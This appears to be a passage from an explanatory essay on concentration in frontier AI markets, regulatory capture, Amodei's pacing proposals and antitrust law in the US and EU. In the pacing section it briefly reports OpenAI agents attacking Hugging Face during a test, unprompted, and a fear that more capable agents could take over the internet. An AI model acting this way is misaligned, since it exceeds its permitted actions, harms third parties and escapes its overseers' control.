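A sole developer has less to gain from a better model than a challenger does, because the new model would replace a product it already sells. Suppose the developer earns $8 billion a year, and a new model would raise that to $10 billion but cost $3 billion a year to develop. The extra $2 billion wouldn't justify the cost, but a challenger that could win the whole $10 billion would go ahead. A sole developer that feared foreign rivals would have more reason to invest.

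A field with few developers also tries fewer ideas. West (2026) told a US Senate committee that the market was placing a "singular bet" on AI, which could leave less money for other innovation. The same could happen within AI if every surviving developer followed the same approach, since researchers with a promising alternative would have fewer places to get money and computers.

CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* adds that competition would make the country more resilient by preventing a "digital monoculture", in which everyone depends on similar systems. If each developer's models were unavailable on 1% of days (an invented figure), customers with one supplier would lose service three or four days a year. Customers with three suppliers would lose all of them on one day in a million, provided the failures were unrelated. Three suppliers help much less if they all rent from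 the same cloud company or share a security flaw.

The Centre for Future Generations warns that AI may concentrate power among those who control the supply chain, including model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. Prospect compares this with the railroad era, when alliances of businessmen charged monopoly prices and bribed politicians to let them. A dominant AI developer might not need bribes to gain influence, because officials would depend on it for government services and for advice on how its technology works.

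Dependence on one developer weakens the argument that having fewer developers makes supervision easier. Officials were able to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June partly because other companies' models were still available. If hospitals, banks and the army all relied on one developer, officials who found a dangerous flaw in its model would have to either leave it running or shut down services across the country.

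## How an unintended monopoly differs from a sought one

Many critics agree that frontier AI may end up with very few developers, but they think the leading developers want this outcome. In their view, safety rules exclude newcomers because established firms asked for rules that would do so. If the critics are right, a government that takes the leading developers' advice on safety is letting them decide who can compete with them.

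### Why a firm might ask for regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments have powers that firms lack, such as barring others from entering a market. Each firm has a lot to gain from such a rule, so the firms organise and offer politicians votes and money. Each customer loses only a little and hardly notices. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. *The Interdependence of Hierarchical Institutions* (2019) cites later research in which firms with strong political connections faced lower hurdles at regulatory agencies.

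Established firms can benefit from a rule even when it applies to them. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from an increase in its own costs if the market price rises by more. Suppose a large firm and many small ones sell the same product for $10, and the small firms' costs set the price. A new rule adds $1 per unit to the large firm's costs and $3 to the small firms'. The price rises to $13, and the large firm earns $2 more on each unit it sells.

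Companies that host open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge. A rule that made hosting more expensive would let those developers raise their prices, even if the rule also applied to them.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same rule. Baptists in the American South campaigned against Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could defend the ban on moral grounds and still please the bootleggers, and the Baptists and bootleggers never had to meet. The American Conservative compares frontier AI developers to the bootleggers. But one person can have both motives, since an executive who fears a catastrophe may also own shares in a company that would gain from rules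 to prevent it.

### Which firms lobby for regulation

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, was the loudest supporter of a 2009 bill to give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Smaller cigarette companies opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, studied over 20,000 lobbying reports filed by American companies to test whether this pattern is common.

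In one model, a new rule costs every firm money but drives the least profitable ones out of business, and the survivors take their customers. For a large firm, the extra customers can be worth more than the cost of complying, but only if the rule mainly adds fixed costs. Firms of every size resist a rule that raises only the cost per unit, such as a tax on cigarettes.

American lobbying reports show what a company lobbied on, but often not which side it took. Even the word "support" can mislead, because a company may support a resolution to overturn an environmental rule. For their 2024 draft, Macedoni and Weinberger classified more than 3,000 reports by hand and used them to train software that sorted the rest. They put its accuracy at 86–87%.

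In an article on the study, Macedoni and Weinberger explain that a firm at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than one at the 25th. The link is stronger in concentrated industries and where compliance costs are mostly fixed. Firms with heavy debts and equipment that is hard to repurpose tend to oppose regulation. Klement adds in *Companies don't always oppose regulation* that the reports date from 1999 to 2020 and that about two thirds of those with a clear position favoured regulation.

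Macedoni and Weinberger also checked whether large firms support rules in order to shape them, to advertise their quality or to improve their reputation. None of these explained the effect of size. But a large firm may find a sensible rule easier to comply with, and lobbying reports don't show whether it supports the rule for that reason or to exclude others. The financial data cover only listed companies, so the "small" firms in the study are much larger than most start-ups.

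AI companies don't all lobby the same way. According to *Free to Build* (AI Central, 2026), the White House shelved a draft order with 90-day reviews of models before release in May 2026, reportedly after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Their companies own large data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent, so the lobbying fits the study's finding about physical investment. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and Musk endorsed a slowdown four months later.

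### The case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI now does much more of the work of building the next AI, which could leave safety research behind. Second, in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

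Amodei wants developers to slow down together because competition punishes any that does so alone. He prefers a law covering every American frontier developer, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time, so companies should also set standards voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams, they include government power to block models that officials judge unsafe.

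OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing. The company also supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require yearly audits of large developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. OpenAI says it wants to reduce catastrophic risks. It also has an ordinary commercial reason to support the bill, because the July version would stop states from adding their own audit rules.

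### The charge of capture

David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. In the post quoted by Townhall, he argued that two companies with a duopoly don't need anyone's permission to do so. He said they also have commercial reasons to slow down, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to huge claims for damages. He objected to making outside evaluators police competitors that aren't at the frontier. If the two companies refused to slow down until they got the rules they preferred, he would take it as proof that they were seeking regulatory capture.

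Sacks's advice works only if both Anthropic and OpenAI follow it. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic loses customers and frontier AI keeps advancing. Sacks also told them to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between competitors.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei is currently winning the race he is asking to slow.

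The American Conservative sees a financial motive for a joint slowdown. Developers lose money because each has to keep up with the others' spending, and a slowdown would let all of them spend less without being overtaken. This is plausible, but a slowdown alone would attract competitors. If customers spend $100 billion a year and the slowdown cuts each developer's fixed cost from $10 billion to $6 billion, the square-root formula leaves room for four developers instead of three. To keep the savings, the existing developers would also need a way to keep newcomers out, such as expensive safety rules.

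Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said three days after Amodei's essay that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, regardless of the justification. Lawfare warns that a detailed agreement on when developers may bring models to market could look like one of the kinds that courts condemn regardless.

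Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The positions below come from The Indian Express and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

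| Person | Position |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Some safety conversations need a narrow waiver |
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | The company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google need no waiver |
| Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere | A small group of companies shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver |
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman | Regulation plus an exemption sounds like "moat-digging" |
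| Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Existing law seems sufficient, and developers can bring him specific concerns |
| Jonathan Kanter, former head of the same division | Legitimate work on safety needs no exemption |

Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different activities. Sharing a newly discovered weakness in a model resembles sharing news of a computer virus, which the antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to break the law. Agreeing on how fast to train models or when to release them directly limits competition, and the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether that is legal, according to Mondaq. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says a law on joint research gives only partial protection. Lehane is probably right about OpenAI's talks, and Amodei is right that agreeing on pace is legally risky.

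Officials could reduce the uncertainty without an exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explores how antitrust policy could make room for joint safety work while keeping its core principles. Lawfare suggests that the agencies could announce that they will weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research. In December 2024, they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. But new guidance would not bind the courts or stop private companies from suing.

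A Senate proposal would exempt only the sharing of information about certain threats, including loss of control over AI, biological attacks and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. If the last category covers distillation, the exemption could help leading developers cut off followers that train on their models' outputs.

### What evidence would tell the accounts apart

A firm that wants to exclude others should favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026). Exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue fits that description, but letting the government block models fits it less well. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that this power would restrict open-source AI, which competes with Anthropic's models. A developer can correct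 a model on its own servers after release but can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so officials may well be stricter with open-weight models.

Lobbying over thresholds is harder to interpret. A leading developer that wants small companies covered may be trying to burden them, or may worry that a small company could build a dangerous model. Its position on public funding for safety tests would be better evidence of its motive, because such funding lowers a newcomer's costs without weakening the tests. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long run.

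A company's attempt to shift a duty onto others is better evidence of self-interest. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to put duties on companies that build on general-purpose models rather than on the companies that make them. Concern for safety alone can hardly explain this, because the maker of a model usually knows the most about its dangers.

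The positions a firm took before it led the market are also evidence of whether it sought a monopoly. Amodei asked the US Senate for a testing and auditing regime in July 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead and Anthropic had little revenue. The timing is evidence that he was sincere, although a company that expects to lead one day might ask for the same thing. Altman's call for regulation that year is weaker evidence of OpenAI's intent, because OpenAI was already ahead.

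Sacks's test was whether the companies would slow down without getting the rules they want. Anthropic has since let in outside evaluators and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If followers need four to seven months to catch up, six weeks is about 20% to 35% of Anthropic's lead. That is a real sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have started on time, but outsiders can't check whether it would have. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

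On this evidence, Amodei's concern looks sincere, but his proposals could still help his company and hurt newcomers. America's 1962 drug rules may have helped large companies without any regulatory capture, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, warns of the same risk in AI.

### Why the difference matters in American law

American law does not forbid a firm from being a monopoly. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that illegal monopolisation requires a firm to have acquired or kept monopoly power wilfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident. Grinnell, which controlled 87% of the market for certain burglar and fire alarm services, lost partly because it had bought its competitors.

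The 1945 Alcoa case shows how hard it can be to tell an accidental monopoly from an intended one. Alcoa made over 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. Appeals court judge Learned Hand accepted that a firm might have a monopoly "thrust upon" it, for example if the market had room for only one efficient producer. But he ruled against Alcoa because it had kept adding capacity before new demand appeared, leaving nothing for newcomers. A developer that reserves chips years ahead similarly secures capacity before it is needed. Later courts have been much less willing to treat ordinary expansion as exclusion, so a case against such a developer would probably fail today without further evidence, such as contracts that stopped suppliers from serving rivals.

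A monopoly that a firm sought through lobbying may be as legal as one that nobody wanted. In the 1950s, American railroads funded a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and disguised some of it as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court ruled in *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act did not apply, even if the railroads wanted to destroy their competitors, because people have a right to petition the government. The main exception is for shams, such as baseless lawsuits meant only to delay a rival. If Anthropic and OpenAI persuaded Congress to pass a law that excluded newcomers, their motives would hardly matter under the Sherman Act. A private agreement between them to slow down AI development would not have this protection.

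### How European law differs

European Union law doesn't forbid dominance either, but Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. Courts usually presume that a firm with at least half of a market is dominant. Abuse includes charging unfair prices as well as excluding rivals, whereas an American monopolist may charge whatever customers will pay. A developer that became dominant by accident could therefore break European law just by charging unfair prices, though authorities rarely bring such cases because a fair price is hard to establish.

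Article 101 covers agreements between competitors. It allows some agreements that restrict competition if they don't eliminate it and are necessary for a benefit that customers share. The lawyer Stijn Huijts concludes that developers may be able to discuss common safety standards, provided this doesn't make it harder for others to enter the market or expand.

Lobbying might also carry more risk in Europe. The Max Planck Institute's *When does Lobbying Violate Competition Law?* (2026) presents Francisco Beneke Avila's argument that a company abuses its political rights if it repeatedly tries to capture a regulator, and that authorities may punish it if it then pushes for anti-competitive rules. This is a proposal, not settled law.

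### Remedies when nobody has broken a rule

Some governments can act without proving misconduct. In 2009 the British competition authority ordered BAA, which owned seven airports, to sell three of them because common ownership weakened competition. BAA had not broken competition law. In the 1970s, Senator Philip Hart proposed a similar power for the United States. His bill presumed monopoly power where four or fewer firms had half of an industry's sales, but let a firm avoid a break-up that would sacrifice substantial economies of scale. Congress never passed it.

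Frontier developers could well use a defence like that. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year and each developer has fixed costs of $30 billion a year. If a court split a lone developer in two, each half would have $25 billion under the formula to cover its fixed costs, and would lose $5 billion a year. A court could instead order the developer to license its weights to competitors, since copying them costs almost nothing. But the competitors would have to protect the weights from theft, and the developer would have less reason to pay for the next model.

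Governments can also help competitors directly. The American government built aluminium plants during the Second World War and then sold many of them to Reynolds and Kaiser, which ended Alcoa's monopoly without a break-up. Public data centres on a much larger scale than today's could play a similar part in AI. *Certified Safe* proposes subsidies to help small and new developers through the approval process, partly funded by application fees.

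Requiring firms to disclose their lobbying takes less work and doesn't require anyone to judge motives. In *Why Regulating Lobbying Matters for Competition*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Vitale (2026) says that officials need to consult the firms they regulate, but that too little transparency can lead to rules that favour some of them. If developers had to publish the changes they requested to a safety bill, a newcomer could see who had asked for a lower threshold and object before the vote.
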